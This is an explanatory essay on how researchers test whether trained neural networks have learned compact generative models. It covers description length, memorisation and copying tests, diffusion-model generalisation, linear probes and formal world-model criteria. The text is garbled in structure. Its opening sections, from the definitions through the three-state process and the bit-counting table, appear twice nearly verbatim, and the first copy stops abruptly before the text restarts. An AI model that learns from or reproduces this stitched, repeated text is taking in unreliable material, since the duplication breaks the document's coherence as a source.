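# Testing whether trained neural networks have learned compact generative models of their inputs

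## What does it mean to say that a network has learned a compact generative model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. In one common training task, next-symbol prediction, the network receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Large language models learn this way, with words and fragments of words (tokens) as the symbols. To turn an input into an output, a network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position in the sequence has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

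A network that predicts well may have stored its training examples, picked up a large number of local regularities, or found something close to the process that produced the data. Researchers usually call this last possibility a "world model". Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. The term now has so many uses that, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), their range "conceals as much as it reveals". In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several competing definitions and describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. From weakest to strongest, the scale consists of a lookup table of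 stored answers, a map, an orrery (a mechanical solar system with moving planets), and a simulator that can answer what-if questions.

A compact generative model encodes the process that produced the data in a form much shorter than a list of the data themselves.

### A process with three states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) introduce their experiments with the zero-one-random process, which emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then starts over. They describe it as a hidden Markov model, which is a set of hidden states together with the probabilities of emitting each symbol and moving to each next state. This model has three states. In S0 it emits 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits 1 and moves to SR. In SR it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0.

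These states and rules are the generator. The machine's current state is called the latent state because an observer sees only the symbols. For example, a 1 could have come from S1 or from SR. Even an observer who knows all the rules has to infer the machine's state from the symbols, which is why Shai and colleagues stress that predicting a process is harder than generating it. Experimenters like such processes because they wrote the rules and can check a network against them, whereas nobody has the corresponding rules for English text.

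If the machine starts at S0 and runs for 30 symbols, it completes ten cycles. Twenty of the symbols are certain and ten are random, so it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings, out of about a billion possible strings of that length. A table of all 1,024 takes 1,024 × 30 = 30,720 bits. In a simple code, the three-state generator takes only 12 bits, with two bits per state to record what it emits (0, 1 or random) and two more to record which state comes next. Specifying a particular string takes another 10 bits, one for each random choice.

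The table also needs those 10 bits, as a row number, so the two encodings differ only in their fixed part, which is 30,720 bits for the table and 12 for the generator. The 12 bits don't include whatever reads and carries out the rules, but a table needs a reader too. Doubling the strings to 60 symbols raises the number of rows to 1,048,576 and the size of the table to nearly 63 million bits, while the generator stays at 12 bits.

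### Counting the bits

The number of bits that it takes to write something down in an agreed code is its description length. Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents a whole theory of learning built on this quantity. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data, so a learner that can compress the data more has learned more about them. In the simplest version, one describes the data D in two parts, first a hypothesis H and then the data with the help of the hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total

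L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H), so data that are more probable under the hypothesis take fewer bits to describe.

Suppose the machine produces one 30-symbol string after another, starting each from S0. The table and the generator both give each permitted string a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding a string with either one takes 10 bits. Writing it out symbol by symbol takes 30 bits.

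| Encoding | Fixed cost, L(H) | Cost per string | Total for 100 strings | Total for 10,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol by symbol | 0 | 30 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Table of all 1,024 strings | 30,720 | 10 | 31,720 | 130,720 |
| Generator | 12 | 10 | 1,012 | 100,012 |

The table saves enough bits to offset the length of its own description only after 1,536 strings, while the generator does so with the first. Both need the same number of bits per string, and a prediction score measures only that number, since the standard training loss of a next-symbol predictor is −log P of the data. Compactness depends on the length of the model's own description, and a network's prediction score, however good, provides no information about that length.

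Like any such figure, the 12 bits depend on my choice of code, but a standard method reduces the dependence.

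## What does it mean to say that a network has learned a compact generative model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. In one common training task, next-symbol prediction, the network receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Large language models learn this way, using words and fragments of words, called tokens, as the symbols. To turn an input into an output, a network computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position in the sequence has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

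A network that predicts well may have stored its training examples, learned many local regularities, or found something close to the process that produced the data. Researchers usually discuss this last possibility under the name "world model". Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. The term is now used so broadly that, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), its range of uses "conceals as much as it reveals". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several of the competing definitions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. The scale starts at its weak end with a lookup table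 of stored answers, followed by a map, an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system with moving planets), and a simulator that can answer what-if questions.

A compact generative model encodes the process that produced the data in a form much shorter than a list of the data.

### A process with three states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces its experiments with the zero-one-random process, which emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then starts over. The paper describes this process as a hidden Markov model, which is a set of hidden states together with the probabilities of emitting each symbol and moving to each next state. The process has three states. In S0 it emits 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits 1 and moves to SR. In SR it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0.

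These states and rules are the generator. The machine's current state is called the latent state because an observer sees only the symbols. A single 1, for example, could have come from S1 or from SR, so even an observer who knows the rules perfectly has to work out from the symbols where in the cycle the machine is. Shai and colleagues stress that this makes predicting a process harder than generating it. Experimenters like such processes because they wrote the rules themselves and can check a network against them, whereas nobody has the corresponding rules for English text.

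If the machine starts at S0 and emits 30 symbols, it completes ten cycles. Twenty of the symbols are certain and ten are random, so the machine can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings, out of about a billion of that length. A table of all 1,024 takes 1,024 × 30 = 30,720 bits. In one simple code, the generator takes only 12 bits, because each of its three states uses two bits to record what it emits (0, 1 or random) and two to record which state comes next. Specifying a particular string takes another 10 bits, one for each random choice.

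The table also needs those 10 bits, to specify the row, so the two encodings differ only in their fixed part, which is 30,720 bits for the table and 12 for the generator. The 12 bits don't include the machinery that reads the rules and carries them out, but a table needs a reader too. Doubling the length of the strings to 60 symbols increases the table to 1,048,576 rows and nearly 63 million bits, while the generator's fixed part stays at 12 bits.

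### Counting the bits

The number of bits that it takes to write something down in an agreed code is its description length. Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents a theory of learning built on this quantity. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description of them, so a learner that can compress the data more has learned more about them. In the simplest version, one describes the data D in two parts, first a hypothesis H and then the data with the help of the hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total

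L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to describe what the hypothesis does not determine about the data. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H), so the more probable the data are under the hypothesis, the fewer bits they need.

Suppose the machine produces strings of 30 symbols, starting each one from S0. The table and the generator both give each permitted string a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding one with either takes 10 bits, compared with 30 bits for writing it out symbol by symbol.

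| Encoding | Fixed cost in bits, L(H) | Bits per string | Total for 100 strings | Total for 10,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol by symbol | 0 | 30 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Table of all 1,024 strings | 30,720 | 10 | 31,720 | 130,720 |
| Generator | 12 | 10 | 1,012 | 100,012 |

The lookup table shortens the total description only after 1,536 strings, while the generator does so from the first. Both need the same number of bits per string, and a prediction score measures only that number, since the usual training loss of a next-symbol predictor is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the data. Compactness depends instead on the number of bits needed to describe the predictor itself, which is 2,560 times larger for the table than for the generator, even though their prediction scores are identical.

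The figure of 12 bits depends on the code. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard way to reduce that dependence, is the length of the shortest program, in some general-purpose language, that prints the data and then halts. Grünwald illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. If the sequence repeats 0001, a one-line loop prints it. If it comes from tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. A sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s falls in between. So does a long output of the zero-one-random machine, because a program can generate two of every three symbols by rule but must store the third, which is random.

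Switching to another general-purpose language changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The choice of language therefore matters little for long data, but it can matter for 30 bits, so a statement like "the generator takes 12 bits" is meaningful only if the code used to measure it is specified. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice people measure description lengths in more restricted codes.

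### A model as a program, a map or a set of symmetries

In *Compositional Symmetry as Compression*, Giulio Ruffini (2025) defines a model as the short program that generates a given dataset. When the data contain real randomness and no short program prints them exactly, Ruffini takes the best compressor to be a statistical one. Earlier, in *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity*, Ruffini (2016) counted any program that generates the data as a model and called only the shortest one "optimal". By that definition the table is also a model, though the worst kind, since it only prints stored bits.

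The same short program can also be described in two other ways. The first is as a map from a few parameters to the data, which here turns the ten random bits into the thirty symbols. The second is as a set of symmetries, meaning changes that turn one permitted string into another. In the zero-one-random process, flipping the random bit in any one cycle is such a change, and combinations of these ten flips can turn any of the 1,024 strings into any other. Ruffini is interested in smooth versions, such as images of a hand that turns and flexes, where a few angles determine the values of an enormous number of pixels.

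The three readings suggest different experiments. If the model is read as a program, one can try to write out what the network computes and count the bits. If it is read as a map from few parameters, the activations should contain a small number of coordinates that vary with the latent state. If it is read in terms of symmetries, one can change the input and check the output. For example, flipping the random bit in the second cycle should not change any of the network's predictions for later symbols if the network has the generator.

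### Encoding, behaviour and brevity

"The network has learned the generator" runs together three claims, and an experiment that supports one of them may leave the other two untouched.

The encoding claim is that a simple function can recover the latent state from the network's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) builds its formal criteria around this claim. The behaviour claim is that the network produces the outputs expected of a system that had the generator, on new inputs and perhaps on new tasks. The brevity claim is that whatever the network uses to produce those outputs has a short description.

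A table can satisfy the behaviour claim without satisfying the brevity claim. The next symbol can be predicted by finding all the rows that begin with the symbols so far and counting how they continue. After 01, half the rows continue with 0 and half with 1, so each has a predicted probability of one half. After 010, every matching row continues with 0. No predictor does better on any of the first 30 symbols. Li and colleagues give a similar case, a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. The program makes no errors, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The table above fails at the 31st symbol because it has no rows that long, but a large enough table would pass any test of limited length.

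The table does have a short description, because the 12-bit generator plus a few instructions will print it. The claim of brevity therefore has to be about what the network actually uses, in the form in which it is stored. Suppose the rows are stored in the order in which the strings happened to arrive. There are 1,024! possible orders, so recording the order takes about 8,769 bits, and almost none of the orders can be described in many fewer. Ruffini makes the same calculation for a shuffled stack of images, whose shortest description consists of the rule for the images plus the order of the stack. Ruffini also proposes measuring waste by dividing the complexity of the function by the length of the shortest specification of the network that computes it. On the figures above, the shuffled table scores roughly 1 in 730.

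Real networks have a similar residue. Training starts from random weights, so the exact final weights always contain much that is accidental, and we shouldn't expect a short program to reproduce them exactly. But we can hope for a short account of how the network gets from input to output. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) states a stricter version of this idea. If a program has a succinct algorithm, and a fixed procedure turns the algorithm into the program, then the algorithm is a witness that the program's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Most large programs have no such witness. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all n-bit strings can have one. This is not evidence that trained networks lack short descriptions, because training does not draw networks at random from all possible ones. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who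 claims that a particular network has one.

The encoding claim can also be true when the encoded state has no effect on the network's behaviour. As Li and colleagues themselves note, a network could carry the latent state in one part of its activations while its later layers use only another part. A researcher could then read the state from the activations, but changing it would not change the output.

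### The rival explanations

Suppose a network predicts well and a probe, a simple function fitted to the network's activations, can recover the latent state. At least five explanations other than a compact model could account for these results.

| Rival explanation | Prediction if the rival is right | Prediction if the network has a compact model |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accuracy falls on strings absent from training | Accuracy holds on new strings |
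| Information already plain in the input | The same kind of probe reads the state about as well from the raw input | The probe needs the trained network's activations |
| A probe that does the work itself | The probe also learns arbitrary labels | The probe learns the true state far better than arbitrary labels |
| Next-token partition | The network merges states that allow the same next symbols | The network keeps such states apart when their futures differ |
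| Bag of heuristics | Errors appear where a small change takes the input outside the local rules | One set of rules covers the changed input too |

Memorisation is the most familiar alternative. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the information a model holds about its particular dataset from the information it holds about the process behind the data, and counts only the former as unintended memorisation. If a network had only stored eight of the 1,024 strings, then after three or four random bits of an unseen string it would have no stored string that matched, whereas a network that had learned the generator could continue predicting. For toy processes, a network's small size seldom rules out memorisation, because the table is small too. The smallest transformer whose capacity Morris and colleagues list has about 80,000 parameters and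 could store about 339,000 bits of random data, eleven times the size of the table of 1,024 strings.

The input itself can reveal the latent state. Transformers usually receive some code for the position of each symbol, and when the machine always starts from S0, the position alone determines the state, which is S0 at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on. If the code has a separate slot for each position, a linear probe can read the state from it perfectly before any training, so perfect probe accuracy on the activations would not be evidence of learning.

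The probe may instead have learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and found that one popular kind of probe learned those labels nearly as well as it learned real parts of speech. A probe that can tell the thirty positions apart can likewise learn any assignment of three labels to them, not only the one that matches S0, S1 and SR.

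The next-token partition groups together latent states that allow the same next symbols. The zero-one-random process cannot distinguish this partition from the states themselves, because its three states allow three different sets of symbols: only 0, only 1, or either. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a process that can. A walker stands on one of five positions in a line and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. Each end of the line forbids one move, while the three middle positions allow all three, so the partition has three groups for five states. A network cannot discard the information about which middle position the walker is on, because it needs that information to predict when the walker will reach an end. But it may work out the legal moves from the history each time, and treat the middle positions as the same when it has to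 learn something new about them.

The remaining possibility is a bag of heuristics, many local rules with no single model behind them. Even the zero-one-random process can be predicted this way. The next symbol is 1 after 00, 0 after 11, random after 01, 0 after 010, and 1 after 110. From the third symbol on, these five rules predict as well as any predictor can, and none of them refers to a cycle or a state. They take up barely more room than the generator, so for a process this small, counting bits would not show which of the two a network has learned, but corrupting a symbol might. Suppose the generator emits 0110 and we change the final 0 to 1. The fifth symbol will still be 1. A network that tracks its position in the cycle will predict that, whereas the rule for 11 gives 0.

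Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. If a probe finds the state in such a network and an intervention exposes a brittle rule, both results could be correct.

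## How is learned structure told apart from stored training examples?

Experimenters who wrote the generator of the training data can test for memorisation by withholding some of its output from training, such as part of a game tree, and checking the network's predictions on the withheld part. With photographs or English text, researchers look for copies of training examples in the network's output, compare networks trained on different data, or estimate how much a network could have stored.

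### Looking for copies

A small distance between a generated image and its nearest training image is weak evidence of copying by itself, because a new photograph of a face may also lie close to some face in the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, therefore compare a sample of the model's output with a fresh sample of real data not used in training. They measure how far each item in both samples lies from its nearest training item, then pair every generated item with every fresh one and count how often the generated item has the larger distance.

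If the model matches the real distribution, the generated item is farther from the training data than the new real item in about half the pairs. A much lower fraction is a sign of copying, because it means the output lies closer to the training data than new real data do. For example, if three new real images lie at distances 3, 5 and 8 from the training set and three generated images lie at 1, 2 and 4, the generated image is farther in only one of the nine pairs. With more than 20 items in each sample, the count can be converted to a standard score, which is near zero for a good model and strongly negative for one that copies.

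A model may copy training examples in one region of the data and do badly in another, and the two can cancel out in an average score. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into cells and score each one separately. In their test, a variational autoencoder (an older kind of image generator) trained on handwritten digits scored −8.54 in one cell, where its digits were far too close to the training digits, and +3.30 in another, where they were farther from the training digits than real ones were. Many standard quality scores compare generated and real images only in aggregate, so a model that reproduces its training set does well on them.

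The test needs a good measure of distance, since a copy shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original when compared pixel by pixel. The test also has little power when the generator has few possible outputs. If the training set contains nearly all 1,024 strings of the zero-one-random process, fresh strings will match training strings exactly, and a table will pass as easily as the generator. A model could also pass by assembling each image from pieces of several training images.

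### Two networks with no images in common

A diffusion model generates images with a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise. Training takes a clean image x, adds random noise of size σ to get a noisy image y, and adjusts the network to bring its output as close as possible to x in squared error. Many clean images could have led to the same y, so the best output is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. This average is written E[x|y], and it gives the direction in which noisy images become more probable most steeply:

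∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x|y] − y) / σ².

Here p_σ is the distribution of noisy images. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in this direction while the noise level falls.

A network that met this training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images. With a finite training set, E[x|y] is a weighted average of the training images, and the weight of image xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). As y approaches one training image, the weight of that image rises and the next step moves y closer still, until y matches it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to reach the objective. It therefore matters what a real network has learned instead of this lookup table.

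In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this on face photographs reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates, trained two networks of the same design on sets with no images in common, and used both to generate images from the same noise.

| Images in each training set | What the two networks produced |
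|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of images in their own sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face as each other, unlike the images in either set |

Two networks that only copied whole images from training sets with no images in common would have produced different faces, so the result at 100,000 training images rules out such copying. At that size, the networks also removed noise equally well from new faces and training faces. However, from at least one starting noise, the two networks diverged about halfway through generation and produced different faces.

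*Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models* (Campagne, 2025) reports the same transition in a diffusion model trained on galaxy images, and finds that two other kinds of generator also had trouble with training sets below roughly 100,000 images. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) combines the split-data design with a nearest-copy comparison, using the other network's training set as the control. Networks trained on 1,000 faces or fewer largely reproduced their training images. With 3,000 or more, the generated images were no closer to the network's own training set than to the control set.

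The number of training images at which a network stops copying and starts producing new images also depends on the network's design. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several variants of one design on the same 1,000 faces, changing the number of pooling layers. These layers shrink the image inside the network, which lets each output pixel depend on a wider area. With two pooling layers the faces were badly distorted, with three they were new and fairly realistic, and with four they were mostly copies of the training images.

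### How much can a network store?

A network cannot have memorised all its training data if the data contain more bits than it can hold. To find out how much language models can hold, Morris and colleagues trained them on data with no regularities to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a string takes 704 bits. No knowledge of the process can reduce that figure on average. If a trained network gives a training string a high enough probability to encode it in 100 bits, the other 604 bits must be in its weights. For N strings, the total is

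stored bits = 704N − L,

where L is the number of bits needed to encode all N strings with the network's probabilities.

As N grows, the total rises and then levels off, and the highest value is the network's measured capacity. This capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for weights kept at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the bits per weight raised it by only about 9 per cent. The largest network in the paper's table has 6.86 million parameters and stored about 25.1 million bits at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings.

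These figures don't carry over to every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers trained on random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured using made-up facts. All such measurements are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

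Counts of stored bits can be zero even when training has clearly changed the network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the method to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished language model. Before adapter training, one such model, trained on ordinary text, needed 1,068 bits to encode a random string. Training an adapter on the largest set of random strings reduced this to about 840 bits, even for strings outside the set, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens. But no training string fell below 704 bits, so the method counted no stored bits.

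Unlike random strings, real text has patterns shared across passages, and a network can benefit from learning them. Morris and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. Loss on unseen text rose as the size of the training set approached the network's capacity, and fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing leads to generalisation. The timing of the fall in loss fits this explanation, but we can't tell from the loss curves alone what information the networks shared.

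They also gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the networks completed it correctly. With very small training sets, the networks completed every training passage. With large training sets, the success rate on training passages fell almost to the rate on new passages. A correct completion is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless we know how often the network completes comparable new passages.

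The table of 60-symbol strings from the zero-one-random process takes up nearly 63 million bits, two and a half times what the largest network in the random-string experiment could store. If that network predicted all the 60-symbol strings as well as possible, it would almost certainly be using some regularity instead of the table, but that regularity might still be the five local rules from the previous section. Capacity limits what a network could have stored, but measuring how many bits of structure it learned takes other methods.

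### What else could make two networks agree?

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as the point where a network's output no longer depends on which images were in its training set. Two networks can reach that point and both be wrong. For example, two networks that always produced the same grey square would pass the split-data test. The realistic faces rule out this extreme case, but a shared design could still push both networks towards the same approximation.

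The networks have a strong bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same rearrangement for every face. This loses no information, since a denoiser could unscramble the image, remove the noise and scramble it again. The network nevertheless performed much worse than on ordinary faces. It removes noise from ordinary images by keeping ripples that follow the image's outlines and smooth areas, and shrinking other patterns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that a bias towards these ripples suits photographs and lets the networks learn from so few of them.

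If that bias fully explained the agreement, networks without it should agree less. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of the ripples in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but finds that transformers do not appear to share them. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on separate sets of 30,000 faces, the same noise produced similar images regardless of the training set or design. A bias peculiar to convolutional networks is therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

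Wang and colleagues attribute much of the agreement between deep networks trained on separate image sets to simple statistics of the data. For each set, they calculated only the mean and the covariance, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together, and built the best linear denoiser from these. The two linear denoisers produced almost identical images, which resembled those from the deep networks. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two sets differed in mean or variance, the deep networks agreed much less.

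The deep networks disagreed far more than the linear theory predicts, so simple statistics don't explain everything. Images closer to the linear prediction were more consistent between training sets, but the correlation was only 0.24. Still, the linear denoiser shows that a model can pass the split-data test without giving a very compact account of how faces vary. It copies no face and gives nearly the same output from either half of the data, but it uses the covariance of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image, which contains about 4.7 million distinct numbers.

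### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli propose a more specific account of how convolutional networks produce new images. In these networks, each output pixel depends mainly on a small area of the input, and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, except near the edges. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these two constraints. It is the same weighted average as before, except that the weights for each pixel depend only on how closely the patch around it matches patches from the training images. Distant parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training images, which produces a mosaic.

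Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the constrained denoiser produces a vast number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Almost all of these patterns are new. But if the training images came from a process that tossed one coin to colour the whole image, that process could not have produced any of the new patterns. So a model can produce new images without having learned the process that made its training images.

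The account predicts real networks well. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch size at each noise level, then compared their formula's output with that of trained convolutional networks started from the same noise. Median r², which is 1 when two images match perfectly, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across four datasets. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so no patch contains enough of the picture to determine the number of legs. For a network that also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, median r² fell to 0.77. On the same pictures, the denoiser that copies whole images had a median r² of 0.48.

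Taken literally, the formula is a lookup table of patches, and it needs the whole training set to run. It could pass a nearest-copy test, and probably the split-data test too, since two large sets of faces contain similar small patches. A close match in output doesn't establish that the network stores patches, because a shorter set of rules for edges, skin and eyes might produce very similar pictures.

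The replies mostly concern where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the training images. Levine and Weiss think that neither the data nor locality is enough to explain a network's output. They trained all their networks on the same 1,000 faces, so the data statistics were identical, but some networks copied the faces and others did not. Changing the number of channels or how the network handled the image's edges also greatly altered the output, even when each pixel could draw on an area of the same size.

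The sharp-edged patches are probably too simple as well. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that different networks depart from the copying denoiser in similar ways, and that averages over patches match the networks better at most noise levels. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood put several patch formulas into one framework and let each pixel's weight vary gradually instead of dropping to zero at the patch's edge. This reduced the error for all three formulas they tested. Some improvement was expected because they fitted the weights to a trained network's output, but it held on noisy versions of images outside the training set.

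### Images with a known generator

Besides faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 pictures of a disk, which they generated themselves from five numbers: the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser keeps only the five patterns of pixel change that correspond to small changes in these numbers.

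The five patterns that the network preserved most strongly were close to the ideal ones, so it had found the five ways in which the disks vary. But it also kept some of the ripples found in networks trained on photographs, even though the disk generator doesn't produce them, and it kept more of them as the noise decreased. Because it kept these ripples, it removed less noise than an ideal denoiser would have.

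## When does a probe show that the network itself has worked out a hidden variable?

To fit a probe, a researcher freezes a trained network, runs it on a few thousand inputs whose latent states the researcher knows, and records the activations h at one layer. A linear probe predicts a numerical variable z from them as ẑ = w·h + b. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the squared error small, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs left out of the fitting:

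R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the average of z. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. For a variable with categories, such as the states S0, S1 and SR, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the largest, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations at that layer can recover the variable. But the variable may already have been easy to recover from the raw input, or the probe, rather than the network, may have learned to compute it.

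### World, observation, network, model

Li and colleagues wrote their criteria with both problems in mind. They start with a world W and an observation function α, which turns a state of the world into an input for the network. They then split the network at an inner layer, so that its output is f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁(x) stands for the activations at the split. A world model is a simplified version of the world, M, together with a map φ from the world to M and a map g from the activations to M. The inner layer contains the model if both routes from the world to M give the same answer:

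g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w.

In the zero-one-random process, w is a full run of the machine with its hidden states, α keeps only the symbols, φ picks out the current state, and g is the probe. Li and colleagues' own example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. In this example, the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, and φ is a human reader's judgement of whether a review is positive. g reads off the value of one neuron, which turned out to predict that judgement very well.

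Both maps have to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. If g could be any function, it could unscramble activations that merely preserved the input in scrambled form, then do the whole inference itself. Its success would show only that the data contained the information and that the network had preserved it. If φ could be any function, every network would count as having a world model. One could choose any g, such as the value of the first neuron, and define φ(w) as whatever g returns when the world is in state w. The two routes would then agree by definition, even if M corresponded to nothing anyone would recognise.

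For g, "simple" usually means linear. It is harder to define for φ, because nobody can describe the world of Amazon reviewers mathematically. Li and colleagues therefore count φ as simple if a person can understand it, and admit that this is vague. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately in real networks.

The definition covers only the current state of the world, so a network could meet it by encoding the generator's hidden states without encoding the rules for moving between them.

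### Learned, emergent and causal

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" if no function as simple as g can compute it directly from the input. A model of the zero-one-random states does not meet this condition when every string starts from S0 and the input has a separate slot for each position.

A model is "emergent" if no simple function can compute it from the output. When a network learns to classify reviews as positive or negative, finding sentiment at an inner layer is unsurprising, because the task requires it. The zero-one-random process is also a poor test, because the network's prediction already identifies the state. The walker on a line of five positions is a better test, because the network can predict the next legal moves without distinguishing the three middle positions.

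A model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the sentiment neuron at one of two values while the network wrote text. Human readers judged the text positive at one value and negative at the other. The neuron is causal for sentiment but far from causally complete, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character. Other researchers have made similar interventions on encoded game boards. A probe alone provides no evidence about whether a model is causal, whatever the probe's score.

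### A map of the world in word counts

The "learned" condition is easy to fail. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2 models and used linear probes to recover the places' latitudes and longitudes from the activations. Li and colleagues object that co-occurrence counts, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other in text, already contain a rough linear map of geography.

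Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Suppose the names of places i and j appear near each other with probability

P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij),

where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two names and C depends only on the distance d_ij between the places. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which assign every word a fixed list of numbers, in effect extract the strongest patterns from a normalised table of these probabilities. When the table depends only on distance, the patterns are waves across the map, with the longest waves strongest. A very long wave rises from one side of the map to the other, so it already works as a crude coordinate, and a weighted sum that includes shorter waves gives a finer one.

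Karkada and colleagues calculated patterns for the 48 contiguous US states from distances alone, and these resembled the patterns in word embeddings and in a language model's activations. When they deleted every co-occurrence of two month names from the Wikipedia counts, the embeddings of the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal.

Li and colleagues point out that a raw table of counts has so many columns that a linear function of them can match almost anything. The geographic map is more interesting because it can still be recovered from a small number of dimensions.

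Whether Gurnee and Tegmark's finding fails the "learned" condition depends on what counts as the input. A language model receives a name, not a table of counts, so it must have learned the regularities in the counts during training. But the probe's success gives no reason to think it learned more than which words tend to appear together.

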